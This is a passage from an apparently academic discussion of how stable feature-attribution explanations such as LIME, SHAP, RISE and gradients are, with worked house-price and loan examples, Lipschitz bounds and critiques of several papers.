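| Top one | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top three | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top five | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The sepsis model has 600 inputs (25 measurements at each of 24 times). Two LIME runs agreed on the most important input only 54% of the time, while S-LIME's runs always agreed. But LIME had 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. The results confirm that more samples help, but they do not show that S-LIME does better than ordinary LIME with the same number of samples. S-LIME's test has the advantage that it can stop sampling early when the choice is easy.

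The α in the test is also not a strict error rate for the whole explanation. S-LIME compares only the two leading candidates at each step, and it repeats the test at every step and whenever it enlarges the sample. Each additional test is another chance to accept a difference that arose at random.

### Testing a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use a sequential test, which remains valid when one keeps sampling and retesting until the result is significant. They focus on rankings because these often matter more to users than the exact scores. For example, a scientist who predicts disease risk from a genetic profile will study the genes at the top of the list.

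They also give a test for explanations that someone has already computed. It treats each score as an independent estimate with a normal error and a known standard error. (SHAP scores from one run can be mildly correlated, but they report that the procedures remained valid in their experiments.) If all the standard errors equal σ, the comparison between the highest score x₁ and the runner-up x₂ has the p-value

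$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.01, the first explanation in the near tie has p = 0.48, so the data do not establish which feature is on top. Getting p down to 0.05 would take a standard error of about 0.0036, or nearly eight times as many samples. The clear leader passes easily.

One version of the procedure confirms the first rank, then the second, and so on until a test fails. Another confirms which features belong in the top K, regardless of order. For the near tie, the first version confirms no ranks, while the second confirms that the two leading features belong in the top two.

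*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* requires a separation of at least 0.9 between the distributions of two features' scores, but doesn't give a value that is best in every case. If the distributions are bell curves with equal spread, a separation of 0.9 means that their averages are 2.67 standard deviations apart. Goldwasser and Hooker's test at the 5% level requires a gap of 2.77 standard errors between the observed scores, so the two thresholds are almost the same.

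The same paper finds that a group of features can be more reliable than a ranking. In its LIME results on customer-churn data, the top six features stood apart from the rest in about 60% of cases, but the top four in only about 30%. A user who wants a reliable list may therefore do better with six unordered features than with four.

These tests can extend to pairs of similar houses. If each house's top feature passes at the 5% level and the two features differ, sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the chance of a false result in at least one test is at most 10%. But with enough samples, a lead of 0.400 over 0.399 will also pass, so a statistically significant change isn't necessarily one that matters.

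The threshold for similarity has to depend on how the explanations are used. Two applicants' explanations might differ by only 0.01, yet rank the top two reasons in opposite order. If the lender's letter gives both reasons in no particular order, both applicants get the same letter, so the explanation is stable. If it gives only the main reason, they get different letters. More samples may not help, because the difference may be real. The lender could avoid the problem by treating reasons within a set margin as equally important and giving both.

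## Does a stable prediction function give stable explanations?

The lender's difficulty may start in the model. If a small change in an applicant's record moves the predicted probability a lot, the reasons for the prediction will probably change too. It is therefore tempting to work on the model: train one whose output changes little when the instance does, and expect stable explanations to follow. Whether they follow depends on the explanation method. (A stable model here means one with a small Lipschitz constant. What happens when someone trains it again is a separate question.)

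### A theorem for SHAP

In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues prove that SHAP inherits the model's stability. They work with probabilities because many models have no useful Lipschitz constant. The predictions of a boosted-tree model like Honegger's jump wherever a tree splits, so two houses on either side of a split can be arbitrarily close and still have different predicted prices. The ratio of price difference to distance then has no upper limit, even if it is moderate for nearly all pairs of houses.

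They call a model f probabilistically Lipschitz, with constant L and radius r, if

$$P\bigl[\,|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\bigm|\; \lVert x-x'\rVert \le r\,\bigr] \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where x and x′ are two random instances from the data. At most a share α of neighbouring pairs may break the limit. Explainer astuteness is the corresponding probability for explanations:

$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\bigl[\,\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\bigm|\; \lVert x-x'\rVert \le r\,\bigr].$$

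An astuteness of 0.97 at λ = 4 means that for 97% of neighbouring pairs of instances, the explanations are at most four times as far apart as the instances.

The proof is simplest when no pair breaks the limit. Write f_T(x) for the model's output when the features in T keep their values and all the others take a fixed value, such as 0. SHAP's attribution to feature i is a weighted average of f_{T∪{i}}(x) − f_T(x) over all subsets T that leave out i. Subtracting the formula for x′ from the formula for x gives

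$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x') = \sum_T w_T\Bigl(\bigl[f_{T\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_{T\cup\{i\}}(x')\bigr]-\bigl[f_T(x)-f_T(x')\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Each square bracket compares the model's outputs at two masked instances. Masking cannot move the instances further apart, because they now agree on every masked feature, so neither bracket can exceed L‖x − x′‖ in size. The weights w_T sum to 1, so the attribution to any one feature changes by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. If each of d features changes by that much, the p-norm of the whole change is d^(1/p) times as large:

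$$\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_p \le 2\,L\,\sqrt[p]{d}\;\lVert x-x'\rVert_p.$$

With 16 features, the Euclidean distance (p = 2) and L = 0.5, SHAP's constant is at most 4.

This bound is loose. A linear model with 16 equal weights of 0.125 also has L = 0.5, but its SHAP values change by only 0.125 per unit of distance. Part of the slack is easy to remove, and the rest depends on the model. In SHAP's formula, the masks hide on average half of the squared distance between the two instances, which for p = 2 lowers the constant from 2L√d to L√(2d), or from 4 to about 2.8.

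### The treatment of absent features

The proof assumes that absent features take a fixed value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the treatment of absent features as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and it also affects stability.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, extend the result to the other common choices. One is to average the model's output over values of the absent features drawn from the data as a whole. This leaves the constant at L, because an average of functions that each have constant L cannot change any faster. Another is to draw the absent features from their distribution given the features that are present. For example, if a house has a large floor area, SHAP would then fill in a plausible number of bathrooms for a large house. A small change in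 floor area now has a second effect, since it also changes which bathroom counts are plausible. The constant for the averaged output becomes

$$L + 2BM,$$

where B is the largest size of the model's output and M limits how fast the distribution of the absent features can change.

For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for M based on the inverse of the covariance matrix. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, M is about 1.54. If B = 1 and L = 0.5, the constant rises from 0.5 to about 3.6, and at a correlation of 0.99 it rises to about 10.5.

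In Honegger's Seattle data, M is not finite, because living area and the area above ground together determine the basement area. If either of them changes by one square foot, the new distribution of the basement area has no overlap with the old one, which is the largest change that the measure behind M allows. The model's expected price may still change slowly, because the basement area itself has barely changed. The bound therefore gives no guarantee here partly because of how it measures a change in distribution.

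Another problem with the probabilistic version of the theorem is that SHAP can evaluate the model on inputs that don't occur in the real data. Suppose a house-price model is smooth for every real house but erratic for houses with a floor area of zero, which never appear in the training data. If SHAP sets absent features to zero, it evaluates the model on those houses. The SHAP values can then differ widely between similar houses even though α is 0 on the real data.

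Khan and colleagues recognise that masked instances need a condition. They define β as the share of violations after masking and state that β approaches α if real instances almost never contain an exact zero. The erratic model is still possible under this condition, and it is harder to notice, because the rarer zeros are in the data, the less its bad behaviour there adds to α. The proof also requires the model to change slowly at masked instances, which someone could check by estimating L on those instances.

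### Removing one feature at a time

The same reasoning covers two simpler kinds of explanation. Single-feature removal, which Occlusion and CXPlain use, scores a feature by how much the model's output drops when that feature is removed. RISE, originally designed for images, masks features at random and scores each feature by the model's average output over the masks that keep it.

| Method | Attribution to feature i | Bound on the constant | With d = 16, p = 2, L = 0.5 |
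|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Weighted average of output differences | 2L·d^(1/p) | 4 |
| Single-feature removal | One output difference | 2L·d^(1/p) | 4 |
| RISE | Average output while i is present | L·d^(1/p) | 2 |

RISE has half the constant because its formula contains outputs rather than differences between outputs. Khan and colleagues prove the RISE bound only for models in which no pair breaks the limit. They also claim that single-feature removal needs no condition on masked instances, but the same condition seems necessary there. The formula includes the output with one feature masked, and the proof assumes that this output changes less than the unmasked one.

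RISE's theoretical bound is lower, but that does not make RISE more stable in practice. In the linear model with 16 weights of 0.125, suppose each mask keeps a feature with probability 1/2 and replaces absent features with 0. RISE's exact constant is then about 1.06, compared with 0.125 for SHAP. Every RISE attribution includes half the contribution of all the other features, so when the prediction changes, all 16 attributions change with it. In line with this, RISE was consistently the least astute of the three methods Khan and colleagues compared in their experiments, while CXPlain was highly astute.

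### Testing the theorem

Khan and colleagues varied the model's smoothness by limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant during training. After every update, the training procedure shrank the weights of any layer that exceeded the limit. They trained a four-layer network with a strict limit, a loose limit and no limit. For all three explanation methods, astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ when the limit was stricter.

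The strict limit was expensive, as the accuracy on test images shows.

| Test accuracy | No limit | Loose limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 49.7% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

A change of scale could also produce part of the improvement in astuteness. Halving a model's output halves its Lipschitz constant and every SHAP value, so astuteness reaches 1 at half the λ, but the relative importance of the features is as unstable as before. A strict limit on the Lipschitz constant may flatten a network's outputs in much the same way. Measuring changes relative to the size of the explanation would separate this effect from a real gain in stability.

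A second experiment compared observed astuteness with the lower bound that the theorem predicts. Khan and colleagues estimated the probabilistic Lipschitz property of two neural networks, a linear classifier and a support vector machine on seven datasets, for values of L between 0 and 1. They then averaged the observed and predicted astuteness over a range of λ. The observed value was never below the predicted one. The smallest gap, 0.003, was for CXPlain and a two-layer network on the synthetic dataset Switch (0.948 observed, 0.945 predicted). The largest, 0.761, was for SHAP and a support vector machine on another synthetic dataset, Orange Skin (0.945 observed, 0.184 predicted). Observed astuteness was almost the same in both cases, so the low prediction did not indicate unstable explanations.

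The radius in these experiments was the median distance between two training points, so half of all pairs counted as neighbours. Khan and colleagues chose it to have enough pairs for their estimates. But a model with bounded outputs looks smooth across distant pairs, however erratic it is between them. Orange Skin has ten independent standard normal features, so its median distance is about 4.3. If the model's output is a probability, the outputs for two points at a distance of 4 differ by at most 1, and the ratio of that difference to the distance cannot exceed 0.25. Much of the measured stability may therefore come from the distance between the points. A user who wants to know about nearly identical applicants would need a much smaller radius and far more data.

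Khan and colleagues also compared SHAP and LIME on four benchmark datasets, including HELOC, which contains applications for home-equity credit lines. The table gives astuteness averaged over λ from 0.1 to 1.1.

| | Neural network, SHAP | Neural network, LIME | Logistic regression, SHAP | Logistic regression, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.209 | 0.029 |
| HELOC | 0.130 | 0.506 | 0.177 | 0.045 |
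| COMPAS | 0.276 | 0.515 | 0.160 | 0.352 |
| Adult (incomes) | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

On HELOC, LIME is far more astute than SHAP for the neural network and far less astute for logistic regression. The ranking also reverses between the two models on the synthetic and income data, but LIME leads for both on COMPAS. So neither method is more stable in general, and knowing that a model is smooth isn't enough to choose between them. Scale may again contribute to these differences, because a fixed λ favours the method that produces smaller numbers. Relative input stability, which divides by the size of the attributions, favours the same method as astuteness in only five of the eight comparisons.

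### Gradients need bounded curvature

The proof for SHAP works because SHAP is built from the model's outputs. A gradient is built from its slopes, and a limit on how steep a function is does not limit how fast the slope can change. Consider

$$f(x) = \varepsilon \sin(x/\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

The function f(x) = ε sin(x/ε) with ε = 0.01 has outputs between −0.01 and 0.01. Its slope is cos(x/ε), which is always between −1 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The output is 0 at both x = 0 and x ≈ 0.0314, but the slope is +1 at the first point and −1 at the second. The gradient explanation therefore changes from "increasing this feature raises the output" to "increasing this feature lowers the output."

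With 0 as the reference, this model's SHAP value is f(x), so it never exceeds 0.01 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A steep straight line gives the opposite result, since its SHAP value changes quickly with x.

| Lipschitz constant of | Model | SHAP value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 sin(100x) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1000x | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The stability of gradient explanations therefore depends on the model's curvature, or how fast its slope changes, rather than on its Lipschitz constant. If the second derivatives are never larger than H in any direction, the gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most H. Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant during training does not by itself keep H small. A ReLU network has no finite H, because its slope jumps where a unit switches on.

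Image classifiers have this problem in practice. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) made minor changes to images that substantially altered the attributions but not the predictions, a result that Lin and colleagues use to motivate their analysis. The changes in those explanations had no particular form, whereas Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose in advance what the new explanation should look like.

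Write g for the network's output, h for the explanation and h^t for the target. Starting from an image x, they searched by gradient descent for an altered image x′ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the network's output close to its original value. The search was run on 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. It could make the explanation of a dog photograph look like that of a cat, or like a sign with the words "this explanation was manipulated". The altered images looked nearly the same as the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001.

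One of the six methods was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a baseline to the image and multiplies this average by the difference between the two. The method is complete, meaning that its attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the image and at the baseline. The attack barely changed the output, so it barely changed this sum, but it still rearranged the attributions into a picture the attackers chose.

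Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the problem to the curvature of the surface formed by all images with the same output. The gradient at each image is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small move along it turns the gradient a lot. For example, suppose a model returns a point's distance from the origin. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and the points with output 0.01 form a circle of radius 0.01. Moving halfway around this circle, a distance of 0.0314, reverses the gradient without changing the output.

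They prove that for two points p and p₀ on such a surface, with h now the gradient scaled to length 1,

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here λ_max is the surface's greatest curvature between the two points, d_g is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. For the small circle, the curvature is 1/0.01 = 100 and the bound is 3.14, while the gradient actually changes by 2. The path along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between the points, so two images that are very close in straight-line distance can have very different explanations even if the curvature is moderate.

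The β in the bound (not the β of algorithmic stability) comes from a smooth replacement for the ReLU unit, called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

Softplus is almost exactly a ReLU when β is large, and a small β rounds off the corner. Its slope changes at a rate of at most β/4. At two inputs 0.001 apart on either side of zero, the ReLU slopes differ by 1, but the softplus slopes with β = 1 differ by 0.00025.

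Dombrowski and colleagues therefore keep the original network for predictions and replace its ReLU units with softplus units, with β around 1, only to compute the explanation. This largely restored the original explanations of the manipulated images. Explanations were also substantially harder to manipulate, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed explanations. However, the smoothed network's slopes differ from those of the network that makes the predictions. For example, at z = −1, a ReLU unit has a slope of 0, while a softplus unit with β = 1 has a slope of 0.27.

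For a one-layer network, this softplus smoothing is provably equivalent to SmoothGrad with a suitable choice of noise. In deeper networks, the two methods produce similar-looking maps. Softplus needs only one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy it averages over, typically 10 to 50.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also replaces ReLU units with a smoothed version and varies how closely that version approximates ReLU. Smoother units gave steadily simpler gradient explanations, as the curvature account predicts.

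Averaging restores a link between the model's Lipschitz constant and the stability of the explanation. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the exact average of the gradients has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.8L/σ. With σ = 0.1, the bound for the sine function is 8 instead of 100, and the averaged gradient is practically zero everywhere. This is a sensible description at that scale, since moving by 0.1 in either direction hardly changes the output. Khan and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Sushant Agarwal and others that similarly links the model's largest gradient to the robustness of SmoothGrad and of a version of LIME for continuous features.

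### LIME with binned features

Another option in LIME breaks the link completely. For tabular data, LIME can sort each feature's values into bins, such as quartiles. For each feature, it then records only whether an altered copy falls in the same bin as the instance, and it fits its linear function to these yes-or-no values.

For a house in an average location, the crude house-price model predicts a price in thousands of 200 + 10s, where s is floor area in steps of ten square metres above the average. If s is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the four bins have edges at −1, 0 and 1, and their average predicted prices are 185, 195, 205 and 215. With floor area as the only feature and many samples, LIME's coefficient is the average predicted price in the house's own bin minus the average predicted price outside it.

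| Floor area s | Predicted price | Average in its bin | Average outside | LIME's coefficient for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | 190.1 | 195 | 201.7 | −6.7 |
| −0.01 | 199.9 | 195 | 201.7 | −6.7 |
| 0.01 | 200.1 | 205 | 198.3 | +6.7 |

The model is a straight line, which is as smooth as a model can be. The second and third houses differ by 0.2 square metres in size and 200 dollars in predicted price, yet in LIME's explanations, size lowers the price of one and raises the price of the other by the same amount. The first two houses differ by almost ten square metres but have identical explanations.

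Khan and colleagues, citing an analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), mention this as a limitation of their results. By their definition, tabular LIME with bins is not astute for any model, whatever its Lipschitz constant. The bins cause this, rather than the regression. When LIME switches features off by giving them fixed values, its coefficients, like SHAP values, are fixed linear combinations of model outputs. Lin and colleagues therefore include this form of LIME in their analysis, with a constant that depends on the user's settings.

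### An unstable model rules out stable complete explanations

Completeness gives a result in the other direction. The fixed reference value cancels when we compare two instances:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \bigl[\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')\bigr].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of d numbers is at most √d times their Euclidean length. This proves the inequality used earlier to compare neighbouring instances, that the prediction changes by at most √d times as much as the explanation. It applies to every complete method, including integrated gradients and all the versions of SHAP above. If a boosted-tree model uses 16 features and its predicted price jumps by 16 thousand at a split, the SHAP values of two houses on either side of the split must differ by at least 4 thousand in Euclidean distance, however close the houses are.

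Together with the theorem for SHAP, it confines SHAP's Lipschitz constant to a range:

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt d} \;\le\; L_{\text{SHAP}} \;\le\; 2L\sqrt d.$$

With 16 features and L = 0.5, SHAP's constant lies between 0.125 and 4. For the linear model with equal weights, it is exactly 0.125. The model's constant therefore determines SHAP's only to within a factor of 2d, which is 32 here, so two equally smooth models may differ greatly in how stable their SHAP values are.

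A method that is not complete can fall below the lower limit. For example, the gradient of 1000x is 1,000 everywhere, so it is perfectly stable even though the model's output changes very fast. For gradients, neither the model's stability nor the explanation's stability guarantees the other.

### A bound that assumes too much

A preprint from February 2026 appears to offer a theorem for all explanation methods at once. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index with separate scores for small changes in the instance, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and successive points in time. Each score has the form

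$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta},$$

where Δ, the drift, measures how far the explanation moves. For small changes in the instance, Δ is the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanation after adding random noise. A score of 1 means that the explanation never moves. The score depends on units unless the distance is rescaled first: a drift of 0.4 thousand dollars gives 0.71, and the same drift written as 400 dollars gives 0.0025.

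Their main bound on this drift is

$$\Delta \le L_E\, L_f\, \epsilon,$$

where ε limits the size of the noise, L_f is the model's Lipschitz constant near x and L_E is the Lipschitz constant of the explanation. The proof has two steps. Noise of size ε moves the model's output by at most L_f ε, and a change in the output moves the explanation by at most L_E times as much. The second step treats the explanation as a function of the model's output alone. Two houses with the same predicted price would then have to receive the same explanation.

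SHAP does not satisfy this assumption. In the crude house model, a house with s = 2 in an average location and a house with s = 1 and a location score of 1 both have a predicted price of 220 thousand. SHAP attributes 20 thousand to size and 0 to location for the first house, and 15 thousand and 5 thousand for the second. The gradients also differ, at (10, 20) and (20, 10). No value of L_E can make the assumption true for SHAP or gradients, because the two houses have different explanations despite having the same output.

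Some explanations meet the assumption. A constant explanation does, with L_E = 0. So does a complete explanation of a model with only one feature, where the attribution is the output minus a reference value. With d features, dividing that difference equally among them also meets the assumption. This equal split is complete and has L_E = 1/√d, the lowest value possible for a complete explanation, but users can't learn from it which feature mattered.

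Elsewhere in the paper, Sengupta and colleagues define the explanation as a function of the instance and assume that this function is Lipschitz. A bound on the drift follows immediately, but only because the assumption already says that the explanation is stable. The hard part is proving the assumption for a particular method, as the proof for SHAP does.

Another of their theorems is sounder, and close to the converse above. They call an explanation locally faithful if it changes by at least some fixed multiple of the change in the model's output. By the inequality above, complete methods always have this property, with a multiple of 1/√d. If the model's output jumps at x, no locally faithful explanation can be stable there. They suggest either smoothing the model or measuring stability only away from its jumps.

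The paper's measurements are hard to use as evidence about particular methods. The main table reports a drift of −0.2885 for SHAP under model updates on one dataset, but drift is an average of distances and cannot be negative. In the same table, random attributions drift less over time than integrated gradients on all three datasets, although the paper presents random attributions as an example of extreme instability.

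For SHAP, Khan and colleagues' result can replace the faulty step. If absent features take fixed values and the model has Lipschitz constant L everywhere, the drift is at most 2L√d·ε. With 16 features, L = 0.5 and noise of size at most ε = 0.1, the drift is at most 0.4 and the reliability score is at least 0.71.

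## Can an explanation be stable and still misreport the model?

The easiest way to get a perfect reliability score of 1 is to give every house the same explanation. Suppose a method returns 10 for size and 20 for location, whatever the house or model. Its explanations are perfectly stable but carry no information about the model, because the method doesn't use the model to compute them.

For the linear model f(s, q) = 200 + 10s + 20q, the gradient is (10, 20) at every house. A method that always returns (10, 20), whatever the model, therefore gives the same explanations as the gradient, and comparing explanations of this model cannot show which method depends on it. Both methods violate Honegger's separability axiom, which forbids identical explanations for different objects. Their explanations differ only when the model changes. If the coefficient for size rises to 15, the gradient becomes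 (15, 20), but the fixed method still returns (10, 20) and understates the effect of an extra step of floor area by 5 thousand. Infidelity, which checks an explanation against the model's outputs, would detect this error.

### A loan model with a threshold

An explanation method can also be wrong because it is stable. Suppose a lender uses a model to set the largest loan it will offer each applicant. For incomes below 50,000, the limit equals the applicant's income, regardless of debt. For incomes of 50,000 or more, the limit is 70,000 minus the applicant's existing debt, regardless of income. Two applicants each owe 20,000, but one earns 49,900 and the other earns 50,100.

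| In thousands | Income 49.9 | Income 50.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan limit | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Gradient (income, debt) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| SHAP (income, debt) | (9.9, 0) | (5, 5) |
| Gain from paying off 5 of debt | 0 | 5 |

The SHAP values use a reference applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 30,000. Income still receives half the attribution for the second applicant because it determines whether debt counts.

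The applicants' incomes differ by 200 and their limits by only 100, so completeness does not require their explanations to differ much. The explanations have to differ because the model's reasons for the two limits differ. The gradient changes by 1.41 over a distance of 0.2, a ratio of 7.1, and the ratio grows without bound for pairs closer to the threshold. A method that gave both applicants the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of them. If it gave the second applicant's explanation to both, the first might pay off 5,000 of debt to get a larger loan and gain nothing.

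### When is stability worth having?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would worry about the table for a different reason. They argue that the insight from a single attribution can be too brittle and lead to a false sense of understanding. An applicant who learns that only income counts will probably assume that this remains true after a small raise. On this view, an explanation that fails when income rises by 200 is hardly usable, even if it is correct at the applicant's current income.

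In the loan model, blending the two explanations would also create a false understanding, since debt has no effect on the first applicant's limit. The applicant is missing the range over which the explanation holds. "Only income counts, up to 50,000" is correct and usable, but no single vector of attributions can express it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest a similar remedy, which is to look beyond single points to the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood. Their argument therefore supports measuring and reporting stability more than it supports changing the attributions until they are stable.

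The philosopher Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that robustness is desirable to the extent that we want to find real patterns in the world, so its value depends on what the explanation is for. He traces disagreements about robustness to an unstated disagreement about how far explanations should reflect such patterns. An economist studying who repays loans wants to know whether anything happens at 50,000 outside this model. If equally accurate models have no threshold there (many models can be equally accurate, which is known as the Rashomon effect), the sudden switch is probably an accident of training and the economist should ignore it. The switch still matters to the applicant, because this model sets the loan.

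Hancox-Li also warns that non-robust explanations can be a moral hazard in some contexts. For example, a lender whose explanations change with trivial details could choose the details that make a refusal look best.

Real patterns need not be smooth. If a state benefit stops at an income of 50,000, people's ability to repay may change abruptly there, and a stable explanation would hide that change. Stability between neighbouring instances is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is real, and instability is weak evidence against it. Comparing several models or collecting new data would be a better test.

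One can also defend an unstable explanation as an accurate report of an unstable model. Agarwal and colleagues make the underlying argument, that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does, and the loan example fits it exactly. But LIME with binned features reverses the sign of an attribution even on a perfectly linear model, and someone who saw only the two explanations could defend that reversal in the same way. The defence therefore needs evidence from the model itself. In the loan example, it is easy to change each applicant's debt by 1,000 and see whether the limit moves. With hundreds of interacting features, there are far too many combinations to check, which is one reason people fall back on stability.

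### What smoothing costs

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) examine when robust explanations are necessary and what must be given up to get them. They prove that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model automatically has robust explanations. For gradient explanations, a small Lipschitz constant does not make the model robust enough, because the stability of gradients depends on the model's curvature.

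Tan and Tian prove that composing a non-robust model with a kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but these explanations are less faithful to the original model. A kernel is a weighting function, and one simple way to use it is to average the model's output over nearby instances, giving the closest ones the most weight. Averaging the loan model's output over normal noise added to income, with standard deviation 1 (a thousand), gives the following slopes.

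| Slopes (income, debt) | Income 49.9 | Income 50.1 | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1.41 |
| Averaged model | (0.54, −0.46) | (0.46, −0.54) | 0.11 |

The explanations are now more than twelve times closer together, but both are wrong about the lender's model. Based on the averaged slopes, the first applicant would expect to gain 2,300 by paying off 5,000 of debt, but would gain nothing. The second would expect to gain 2,700, but would gain 5,000.

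Both are exactly right about the averaged model. If the lender knows incomes only to within about a thousand, the averaged model may even be the better one to explain, since nobody can be sure which side of the threshold an applicant falls on. But the slopes are misleading when someone presents them as a description of the original model.

Averaging also distorts the slopes only near the threshold. At an income of 45,000, the averaged slopes are practically the same as the original ones, because the noise almost never reaches the threshold. Khan and colleagues make a related point about Tan and Tian's work, which sorts models into robust and non-robust, whereas probabilistic Lipschitzness allows for models in between. The loan model is one of these, because its gradients are stable for nearly all applicants and very unstable for a few.

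### SHAP scores that mislead for smooth models

Nothing so far rules out explanations that are both stable and correct, at least for a smooth model. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) collect counterexamples for SHAP in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, several from their earlier papers. The simplest has two features that are each 0 or 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
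|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The instance to explain is (1, 1). As long as feature 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so one would expect feature 1 to get all the credit.

SHAP needs the expected output for each set of known features, taking all four rows as equally likely. With nothing known, the expected output is (1 + 1 + 1.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.75. If only feature 1 is known, it is 1. If only feature 2 is known, it is (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. With both known, it is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

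$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

Feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 0.25. The scores are complete, since they add up to 1 − 0.75. Setting absent features to 0 instead of averaging over them does not correct the ranking in this example, since feature 1 then scores 0.5 and feature 2 scores 1.

Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose current values fix the prediction. They call SHAP scores misleading when an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant one gets 0, and both happen here.

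A table of four outputs has no useful notion of smoothness, so they also give a family of Lipschitz-continuous models with features between 0 and 2. A parameter α sets how strongly the model bends. For α = 1/4, their formula simplifies to

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \le 1 \\ 2x_1 - 1 & x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \le 1 \\ x_1 + 7(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \ge 1 \\ x_1 + (x_1-1)(2-x_2) & x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

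If x₁ = 1, the output is again 1 for every x₂. With both features uniformly distributed, the four expected outputs are 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1, the same as before, so the SHAP scores at (1, 1) are again 0 and 0.25. (The paper gives 0.5 for the second score, which is the value for α = 1/2.)

The scores are also stable, as the theorem for SHAP requires. At the neighbouring point (1.01, 1), they are 0.019 and 0.251. Changing feature 2 from its value at that point to any other allowed value moves the output by at most 0.01, while changing feature 1 can produce any output from 0 to 3. SHAP gives feature 2, which hardly affects the output here, thirteen times the score of feature 1, and it does so consistently across the neighbourhood.

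Making the model smoother doesn't correct the explanation. For any positive α, the scores at (1, 1) are 0 and α. With α = 0.01, the model's Lipschitz constant falls from about 10.6 to 1.3, and feature 1 still gets a score of 0.

Whether this counts as misreporting depends on what the user wants to know. SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features. For the plain model f = x₁ at x₁ = 1, it also gives feature 1 a score of 0, because 1 is the feature's average value and there is no difference to explain. The scores are a defensible explanation of why this output is above average, but they are wrong if read as showing which feature controls the output, which is how many users read importance scores. The slopes near the point (1, 1) show this well, since they are 1 or 2 for feature 1 and almost 0 for feature 2.

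Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the expected output as the value of a set of features. The set gets the value 1 if fixing its features keeps the output within a margin δ of its current value, and 0 otherwise. In the four-row example, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0, as one would want.

These corrected scores can be unstable even on the smooth model. With δ = 0.2, fixing feature 1 at (1.19, 1) keeps the output within 0.19 of its current value, so the scores are (1, 0). At (1.21, 1), the output can move by 0.21 with feature 1 fixed, which exceeds δ, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). The model behaves almost identically at the two points. The scores jump because the criterion is yes-or-no, and a different δ would only move the jump to a different point.

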